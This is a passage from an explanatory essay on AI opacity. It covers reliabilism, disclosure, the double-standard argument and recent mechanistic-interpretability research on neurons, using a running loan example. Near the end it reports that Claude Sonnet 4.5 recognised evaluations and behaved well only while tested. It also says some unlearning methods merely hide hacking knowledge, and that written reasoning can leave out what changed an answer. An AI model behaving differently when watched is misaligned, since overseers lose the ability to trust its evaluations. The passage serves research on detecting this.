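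He also describes a way of collecting data that avoids the problem for some purposes. Suppose the bank wants to know how many of its 1,000 borrowers have ever hidden a debt. Each borrower tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" or "no" at random, and those who get tails tell the truth. About 500 borrowers answer at random, which produces about 250 yeses. If the bank counts 310 yeses in total, about 60 of the 500 truthful borrowers must have said yes, or 12%. The bank can't tell whether any one borrower's "yes" is true or random. The method therefore works for research that needs only totals, but not for a decision about a single applicant, which requires her real answers.

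### The reliability view

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. They had good reason to, because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. By contrast, surgeons spent much of the twentieth century removing more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, guided by a theory of the disease that trials later refuted. Someone who prefers a well-tested treatment to a well-explained one could argue that software should be judged the same way.

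The argument for the reliability view can take this form:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if she has good grounds to think that a reliable process produced it.
2. Tests, experience and expert judgement can provide such grounds even if nobody can follow the process.
3. Some opaque AI systems meet this standard.
4. People can therefore be justified in believing what an opaque system tells them.

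Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position of this kind for medicine under the name *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. Its formal statement compares two probabilities:

P(the next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(the next results are trustworthy, given that an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck)

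Suppose two programs that calculate chemotherapy doses have each got their last ten doses right. The first is right 98% of the time. The second has been lucky: it picks at random between two possible doses, and its next dose has only a 50% chance of being right. The reliability of the process justifies a doctor in believing the result, but a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability.

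She therefore needs other signs of reliability. Durán and Jongsma adopt four:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions (verification) and its outputs with experimental data (validation).
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an accident of how they built it.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The methods used to design, code and run the program have a record of their own.
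- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results. Durán and Jongsma give this the most weight in medicine, partly because the same program may be more reliable in one hospital than in another.

The formal statement sets a low bar. A program that chose the right dose 51 times in 100 would be right most of the time and would beat the lucky guesser, but no doctor should use it. The inequality does not specify how reliable a system has to be, which depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

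Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot justify trust in a black box. Suppose engineers use a program P to display how a black box A works, perhaps as a heat map. A doctor who trusts the display needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly. If P is opaque too, she needs another program to explain P, and the problem repeats. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, and Rudin would accept most of it. It does not apply to her alternative, interpretable models, because a model with three rules needs no second program to display it. Durán and Jongsma suggest only that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy is lost.

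A further argument against requiring interpretability is that the word may have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. A law that demanded it would then be hard to obey or enforce, and regulators might do better to tackle bias or error directly. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field, but thinks each field can supply its own, such as a short list of rules for courts or a comparison with known cases for medical images. Regulators could work with such definitions, but would need a different one for almost every use.

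### Reliable for whom, and for how long

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept for the sake of argument that a reliable black box can justify a belief, then ask how long it stays reliable. They imagine a program that estimates how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the program correctly learns to treat their postcode as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still treats the postcode the same way. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody notices because the surgery appears to have worked when the patients recover.

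Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random, would reveal the mistake. They also doubt the comparison with aspirin. How aspirin works is an unchanging natural fact, while many algorithms change as they take in new data, and how they work depends on the people who build them.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of indicators was never complete. Developers can add others, such as a measure of how uncertain the system is about each result. Physicians also have a duty to prevent harm, so they must understand the input data well enough to judge whether an output is reasonable. This answer deals with the factory case in principle, since a hospital that kept checking its data might notice that the postcode had lost its meaning. But it makes the reliability view more demanding, because passing a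 test justifies relying on a system only while the conditions of that test hold, and someone has to know enough about the system to recognise which conditions matter.

Véliz and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a program recommending chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can examine them. Durán and Jongsma attribute this danger to a lack of choice. If the system offered a ranked list of treatments with their risks, the patient could choose by her own values. That helps if the list includes the option she would prefer and she knows what the ranking measures. A ranking by years of survival misleads a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering, unless somebody tells her what it measures. The developer could do so in one sentence, without explaining how the network works.

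Choosing an interpretable program over a more accurate one may lead to avoidable deaths, and some authors have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, because a program helps patients only if doctors use it. This practical argument would no longer apply if doctors became comfortable with black boxes.

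### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede offers a compromise based on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which researchers look for promising ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons to accept them. He argues that opacity matters in justification but can be harmless in discovery.

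His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then found that three geometric properties contributed most to its predictions. From these they constructed a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. After testing the conjecture against unusual knots and revising it, they proved a theorem that limits how far twice the signature can differ from the slope.

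The proof doesn't refer to the network, and its soundness doesn't depend on where the idea came from. People can therefore know that the theorem is true without understanding the network.

Duede concedes less to the reliability view than his compromise may suggest. He thinks researchers will usually need to know the logic behind an output if they treat it as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. He adds that no theory has yet shown network outputs to be reliable on any grounds besides that logic and past accuracy, and that past accuracy falls short of what most sciences require. His example of an output treated as a finding is the prediction of protein shapes by deep learning. Beisbart is more generous about AlphaFold 2, a network that makes such predictions. He writes that, given its record, it seems fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction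 is at least an excellent approximation.

The bank's refusal belongs on the justification side, because once the bank turns the applicant down, nobody will ever find out whether she would have repaid. But the bank's analysts could use an opaque network to look for overlooked signs of risk, check each one separately and put the ones they confirm into a readable model. Rudin allows black boxes for such exploratory work.

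Scientists who rely on a network for more than ideas may still keep some control over it. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti proposes two conditions for this, both matters of degree. A method should respond to the standards of the field (*tracking*), and at least one scientist should be able to explain how it produced its result (*tracing*). Biologists can meet both conditions at each step of copying DNA in the laboratory. A network that recognises cancer from a non-medical mark on the scan fails the first, and its complexity makes the second hard to meet. Ratti still thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about machine learning, because scientists can keep meaningful control over parts of the process that Humphreys neglects.

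### Are people any easier to explain?

The reliability view has another defence. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge may give a reason for a sentence and be sincerely mistaken about what influenced her. Mary, the imaginary doctor whose diagnoses might depend on bushy eyebrows, could be mistaken in the same way.

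Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to oppose it. Slightly reworded, it is:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than the people who make decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

The second premise is weaker, even if the first is true. People may put up with opaque judges because they have no way to make them more transparent. They do have a choice with software, because a developer can select a simpler model, copy it and rerun it with one fact changed. It is then no more unfair to ask more of software than to expect a calculator to be better at arithmetic than a clerk. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and specify two kinds of situation in which they think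 algorithms should be more transparent than people.

Others point out that transparency is only part of what people expect of a human decision-maker. A loan officer can answer questions, change her mind when she hears something new, and lose her job. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that only people can bear moral responsibility, and that they notice things nobody can write down as rules. In their main example, a military system flags someone as a threat for reasons no one can discover. If a soldier decides what happens next, she can look at the video, see that the person is unarmed, and do nothing. If the same system controls a weapon, the mistake may kill someone before anyone can intervene.

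A defender of the double-standard argument can answer that questioning the loan officer may produce only a plausible story. This would weaken the reply if questions served only to find out what caused her decision, but her answer also commits her to a reason. If she says she refused the applicant because of the applicant's debts, a superior can check those debts, ask why she accepted someone who owed more, and hold her to the rule she has given, even if her answer doesn't accurately report what went on in her mind.

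Wood and Rebera argue that people of good character and judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they know enough about what it can do. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about doctors, who are accountable for how they use an MRI scanner even though they do not fully understand how it works. The best reply to the double-standard argument is therefore compatible with the reliability view, provided that someone with the time and authority to disagree with the system reviews its output before a decision is made. Wood and Rebera concede that this is often not the case, since people who supervise machines may be too slow, too poorly informed or too inclined to agree with them.

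### The disclosure view

New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Officials do not disclose the process to families, citing trade secrets and the danger that parents would game the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that this kind of secrecy is typical. Parents lack information that officials have and could publish, which has little to do with the difficulty of reading a neural network.

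A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who has interests of its own. A homeowner who cannot tell good wiring from bad has this problem with her electrician. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and some private ones, make decisions as agents of the public. Their case for disclosure runs roughly as follows:

1. The public needs to know whether the organisations that make important decisions about people serve its interests or their own.
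2. Facts about a system's aims, training data and errors help to show this, and organisations can usually provide them even if nobody can follow the model.
3. Organisations may have selfish reasons to withhold these facts, and they also choose how opaque a model to use.
4. The law should therefore decide what they must disclose, and should not accept the complexity of a model as an excuse for silence.

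On this view, people place their trust in the organisation. Someone who asks whether to trust the bank's software is really asking whether the bank chose, tested and corrected it with her interests in mind. Selbst and colleagues, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, remark that the black box is usually "the villain of the story" when people explain why nobody can be held to account. But a bank that chose to use a black box can be asked to explain that choice.

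*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* reviews four objections to full transparency. Publishing the data would expose private information, people would game the system, companies would lose their competitive advantage, and the public would learn little because sophisticated algorithms are usually inherently opaque.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only under four conditions. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, and applicants must be able to change the relevant facts about themselves. The change must also be worth making, and it must improve their score without making them more deserving. An applicant cannot change her age, for example. She can pay off a debt because she has learned that debts count, but that makes her a better risk, so the bank has no reason to object. If she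 instead moves the debt into her brother's name for a week, she is gaming the system, and the bank has a reason to keep that particular weakness secret.

Cofone and Strandburg think that trade secrets deserve protection only where companies need secrecy to recover what they spent on innovation, which is not the case when a public body has paid for the system. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom they cite, sees little evidence that less secrecy would reduce innovation. Kroll and colleagues, whom Cofone and Strandburg also quote, are more cautious. They warn that tax authorities may need to conceal part of how they select returns for audit, and that explaining a credit decision may expose private financial data. In such cases, Cofone and Strandburg would give different information to different audiences, so that an auditor might see what the public does not. They also propose a test that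 uses patterns in a system's errors to determine when an organisation must disclose more.

The remaining objection, that outsiders would learn little from a complicated model, is harder to answer. Cofone and Strandburg reply that nobody needs a detailed understanding of an algorithm to stop an organisation from serving itself. That is true for a regulator checking whether the bank trained its model on biased records. But the applicant asked why the bank refused *her*, and a full description of the training data does not tell her. If the model is complicated enough, the bank could disclose everything it has and still not answer her question.

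### What each view concedes, and whom it serves

These positions are closer than they first appear. Rudin considers two rules that stop short of an outright ban on black boxes. One would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform. She allows that some task may need a black box, though she has not come across one, and warns that too broad a rule might drive companies away from useful work. Accuracy therefore matters to her too, and much of her dispute with the reliabilists is about how often choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

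Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable result justifies a belief but not yet an action. They describe a program that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. For the baby's safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the program, but they cannot determine from its accuracy which of them is right.

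Cofone and Strandburg grant that some algorithms are beyond human understanding and that some secrets are legitimate. Rudin's discussion of COMPAS also supports the case for disclosure. She writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. In one of her main examples, disclosure would therefore provide the understanding she asks for.

The understanding view serves people affected by a decision best, because they have the strongest interest in challenging a particular result. It also serves the developers who have to find and fix mistakes. The reliability view suits doctors and others who must act on a system's output, and patients who mainly want the right diagnosis. Regulators and the public gain most from the disclosure view, since they judge systems and organisations as a whole.

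Medicine is a favourable setting for the reliability view because doctor and patient usually want the same thing. A lender, by contrast, may profit from refusing people who would have repaid, if identifying them costs more than lending to them would earn. A model can then be reliable by the bank's standards and still wrongly turn away many applicants. So it matters who chooses the standard of reliability, and someone who accepts computational reliabilism in a hospital might reasonably reject it in a bank.

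### Where they disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The views rest on different assumptions about how much of a network researchers can interpret, how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models, and whether tests predict how a system will behave in use. They also differ on how much organisations could reveal if they had to, and on whether explanations help people to rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

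Other questions are moral, such as whether people are owed reasons for a decision even when it is correct. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem only insofar as it interferes with making models work beyond the data that produced them or with helping doctors and machines decide well together. Müller traces the demand for reasons to people's practice of justifying their actions to one another. Another moral question is who should bear the burden of proof. Rudin would place it on organisations that want to use a black box, while the charge of "lethal prejudice" implies that it falls on anyone who would give up accuracy.

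A simplified example separates the two kinds of question. Suppose the bank can choose between an opaque model that is wrong about 4 applicants in 100 and a readable one that is wrong about 5. Among 10,000 applicants, the opaque model makes 400 mistakes, which we assume are never discovered. The readable model makes 500, but some of the people affected can see what went wrong and have the decision reversed. If one in five of the 500 succeeds, 400 mistakes remain, the same number as with the opaque model. Whether as many as one in five would succeed is a question of fact. If fewer did, the bank would have to decide how many extra mistakes it may accept so that every applicant it refuses can learn why, and measuring the models would not settle that.

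## How much of a network researchers can now read

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. It is the most direct attempt to reduce technical opacity, but by late 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how much progress it had made. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that its explanations must describe real causes inside the model and be falsifiable, meaning that some result could prove them wrong. Falsifiability matters because people can invent a plausible story for almost any list of numbers. Researchers therefore usually guess what a part does, then change it to test the guess.

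### Describing one neuron at a time

The simplest method is to run a large collection of text or images through a network, note how strongly one neuron responds to each item, and read the items with the strongest responses. If those items all mention Colorado, researchers might call it a Colorado neuron. They can then test that description by predicting where the neuron will respond in new text.

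Early results were poor. Cammarata (2026) recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The most famous polysemantic neuron (one that responds to several unrelated things) was in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

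### Separating concepts with a second network

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers should look for overlapping patterns rather than single neurons. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the first network's activations. It converts each set of activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them 0, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many nonzero entries.

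The earlier example of three concepts in two neurons shows why the penalty helps. The concepts had the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If the two neurons have the values (1, 0), the autoencoder could account for them as A alone or as 2A + B + C, because B and C add up to (−1, 0). The penalty favours A alone, which is the right answer if concepts are rarely active together. Researchers then describe each entry in the list as they would a neuron.

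The rebuilt activations are only approximate. When A and B are both active, the simple reading method described earlier detects each at half strength, so the rebuilt activations are (0.25, 0.43), half of the neurons' real values. Real autoencoders learn to reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of the remaining errors. When researchers replaced a language model's activations at a single layer with the rebuilt ones, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

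Rudin objects to explaining one model with another that only imitates it, and her objection therefore applies here too. The autoencoder may find real concepts, but the model also uses something the autoencoder missed, and the researchers do not know what it is.

### Tracing a circuit and switching parts off

A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that carry out some piece of the computation. To trace one, researchers start from an output and estimate how much each part contributed to it. A common estimate is a neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

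In the hand-computed network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the output is y = h1 − 2·h2. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes −2. When only one input is 1, h1 contributes 1 and h2 contributes nothing. This suggests that h2 serves to cancel h1 when both inputs are 1.

Researchers test such an explanation by *ablation*, switching a part off, for example by setting its value to 0. If the explanation is right, switching off h2 should raise the last output from 0 to 2 and leave the first three unchanged. The outputs do change from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Ablation is harder to interpret in large networks because several neurons may do the same job, so removing one can change little even though it was contributing.

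In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. This neuron can add only one fixed pattern to the stream, at varying strengths. To find out what the pattern means, Shone and Dunlap use a *J-lens*, which estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce.

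One neuron in a language model pushes it towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An older automated description of the neuron, based only on what activates it, does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the neuron's inputs would see two unrelated topics and call it polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

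The J-lens is an approximation that averages measurements over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding groups of bad measurements.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, published his essay as a working hypothesis. He had helped find the evidence that convinced much of the field that networks use superposition, but he now argued that he and his colleagues had misread it.

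Cammarata's first example is the cat and car neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. His second example is a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads the combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

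He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalisation*. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The letters and the phrase look unrelated to anyone who sees only the finished neuron, but each step was a natural extension of the one before.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. He kept the same size and training data but added design improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for particular kinds.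 On the superposition account, a network short of neurons should instead pack unrelated concepts together.

The two explanations predict different results for this experiment, so it is stronger evidence than a reinterpretation of old examples. However, it used an image network, and the readable network is not the original one. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, although he found that even their least legible neurons had expanded into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

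Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they can arise without it. In the simplest, a network represents two concepts across two neurons as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both neurons respond to both concepts even though each concept could have its own neuron. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Large language models have far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the patterns the neurons add to it must overlap even if each neuron responds to only one concept.

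### What the 90% figure measures

Cammarata's most quoted estimate, based on preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of its neuron *poles* have one main function, often with minor related ones. He estimates that another 7% or so have two related functions and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which largely determines whether the neuron is on, and a second quantity, which can be positive or negative. When the activation is strongly positive, the neuron adds its fixed pattern to the residual stream, and when it is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts that pattern. The positive and negative sides of the activation are called its poles. The "John" neuron has its effect at the negative pole.

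The 90% figure applies to poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron's poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might differ.

The estimate also depends on how weak a response can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who counts the weak responses may conclude that it has several jobs rather than one. In small samples where Cammarata looked only at strong responses, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he does not think a single score is very important, but he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

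The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 therefore can't be read as a measure of progress. The models, the tools and the criteria all changed, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds several criteria in use for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, plays one causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the "John" neuron seems to do, because it has one effect but no coherent set of inputs.

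### Experiments on neurons in language models

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper behind the essay. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, is a mixture-of-experts model and so uses only some of its blocks, or experts, for each token. They looked for three kinds of result that would have shown neurons to be hopeless as units of explanation.

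To test whether neurons matter only in large groups, with each weak response contributing a little, researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model and set the rest to 0. The model's *loss*, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

A neuron might also have too many roles for a short description to cover. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped the results into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

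Finally, the researchers tested whether descriptions were specific enough to predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model that saw only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then switched neurons off and replaced them with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

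The 95% figure is the easiest to achieve, although it sounds the most impressive. A description as vague as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron actually responds to ski resorts. The 73% figure is better evidence because a vague description would lead the model to predict the wrong values. However, it covers only strong responses, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained.

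For a strong model, a 2.9% rise in loss might be more serious than it sounds. Bushnaq pointed out in his discussion of autoencoders that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the first is far harder to reverse by training. An average over ordinary text could also hide serious damage on rare inputs, and rare behaviour is often what people most want to understand.

Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoders do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, examined three standard objections to studying neurons, testing their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the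 neurons' outputs to other layers.

The first objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, contrary to the objection that a pattern's meaning changes from layer to layer. They partly confirmed the last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

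*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on the main directions in which the activations varied. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result fits Cammarata's claim that older designs are messier. But it does show that researchers cannot assume every network has readable neurons.

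### Readable parts, unpredictable wholes

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that three well-known researchers were unconvinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field.

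Potts's complaint was fairer in October than after the November papers, which replaced much of the hunch with measurements. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they refer to different things. A person may be able to describe most of a network's parts and still understand very little of what they do together.

In the hand-computed network, neuron h1 responds when at least one input is on, and h2 responds only when both are. Each neuron has a single job, and both descriptions are perfect, but they don't show that the network detects "exactly one", because that depends on the weight of −2 that connects h2 to the output. Changing this weight would change what the network does without changing either description. If it were −1, the network would produce 0, 1, 1, 1 and detect "at least one", and if it were 0, the network would count the inputs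 that are on.

Cammarata accepts that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter. The number of neurons involved is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

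| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description that took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 33 days without a break and would cover a single token. As Søgaard argued, the model's size alone would keep it opaque even if every part had a clear meaning.

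inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Goodfire left out the shared expert, a block of neurons that is active for every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to the experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in the model that Goodfire used.

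Small errors also compound. If each description is right 95% of the time and an answer depends on ten of them, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Computer programs could read and combine the descriptions, but someone would then have to verify that the programs' summaries were accurate.

Organisational secrecy prevents anyone outside the leading companies from knowing whether any of these findings hold for the companies' own models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of Goodfire's work should carry over, but notes that the designs of those models are not public.

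Testing one explanation of one decision is much easier than understanding the whole network. If the bank's engineers suspected the network had refused the applicant because of her irregular income, they could look for neurons that represent irregular income, check whether her file activated them, and switch them off to see whether the refusal became an approval.

### Why Google DeepMind lowered its aim

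The interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind made a similar choice before the dispute began. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose particular safety problems and use whatever understanding helps to solve them.

Sparse autoencoders were one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with few active entries. The scores improved, but the team did not know what a better score meant for understanding the model. It learned more by trying to use autoencoders for specific tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on an autoencoder's readable concepts would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models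 forget chosen knowledge also went badly, although autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The other reason was that partial understanding had already proved useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *misalignment*, or behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, the measured rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The correction was partial, so 8% may not be the true rate, but the result showed that the 0% was misleading. Nanda used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk on the change of aim, to argue that a simple method can do better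 than a complicated one.

A reader of the announcement objected that research aimed at particular uses rarely leads to great discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what theirs would be good for. The DeepMind team thinks its own work will achieve more in ways other than complete reverse-engineering, but it does not claim that such research is useless or should stop. Nanda has become less hopeful, and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

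In late 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team still stated the wider ambition on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its research. The team called it surprising that nobody knows how large language models work internally, and said it was trying to change this. Some of Anthropic's work is now as practical as DeepMind's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

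Shone and Dunlap also studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A test that only asked the model questions could have missed this.

These successes all involved finding something in a network, and it is much harder to show that something is absent. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment but that "failure to do so tells us little". If the bank's engineers switch off the neurons for irregular income and the refusal stands, they have not shown that irregular income played no part in it, since the model may represent income in other neurons as well.

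### Reading what a model writes

Another source of evidence is the written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, that many language models produce before they answer. Anyone can read it. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a written calculation can determine the answer.

The reasoning a language model writes out may not include everything that affects its answer. Researchers can test this much as they test a circuit, by changing one thing and watching the result. For example, a bank might use a model to review loan files. A researcher takes a file that the model approves and adds a remark that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model now recommends refusal and its reasoning mentions only the applicant's debts, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. The researcher can also alter the reasoning partway through. If she changes a debt of 5,000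 to 50,000 and the recommendation stays the same in case after case, that step probably played no part in it.

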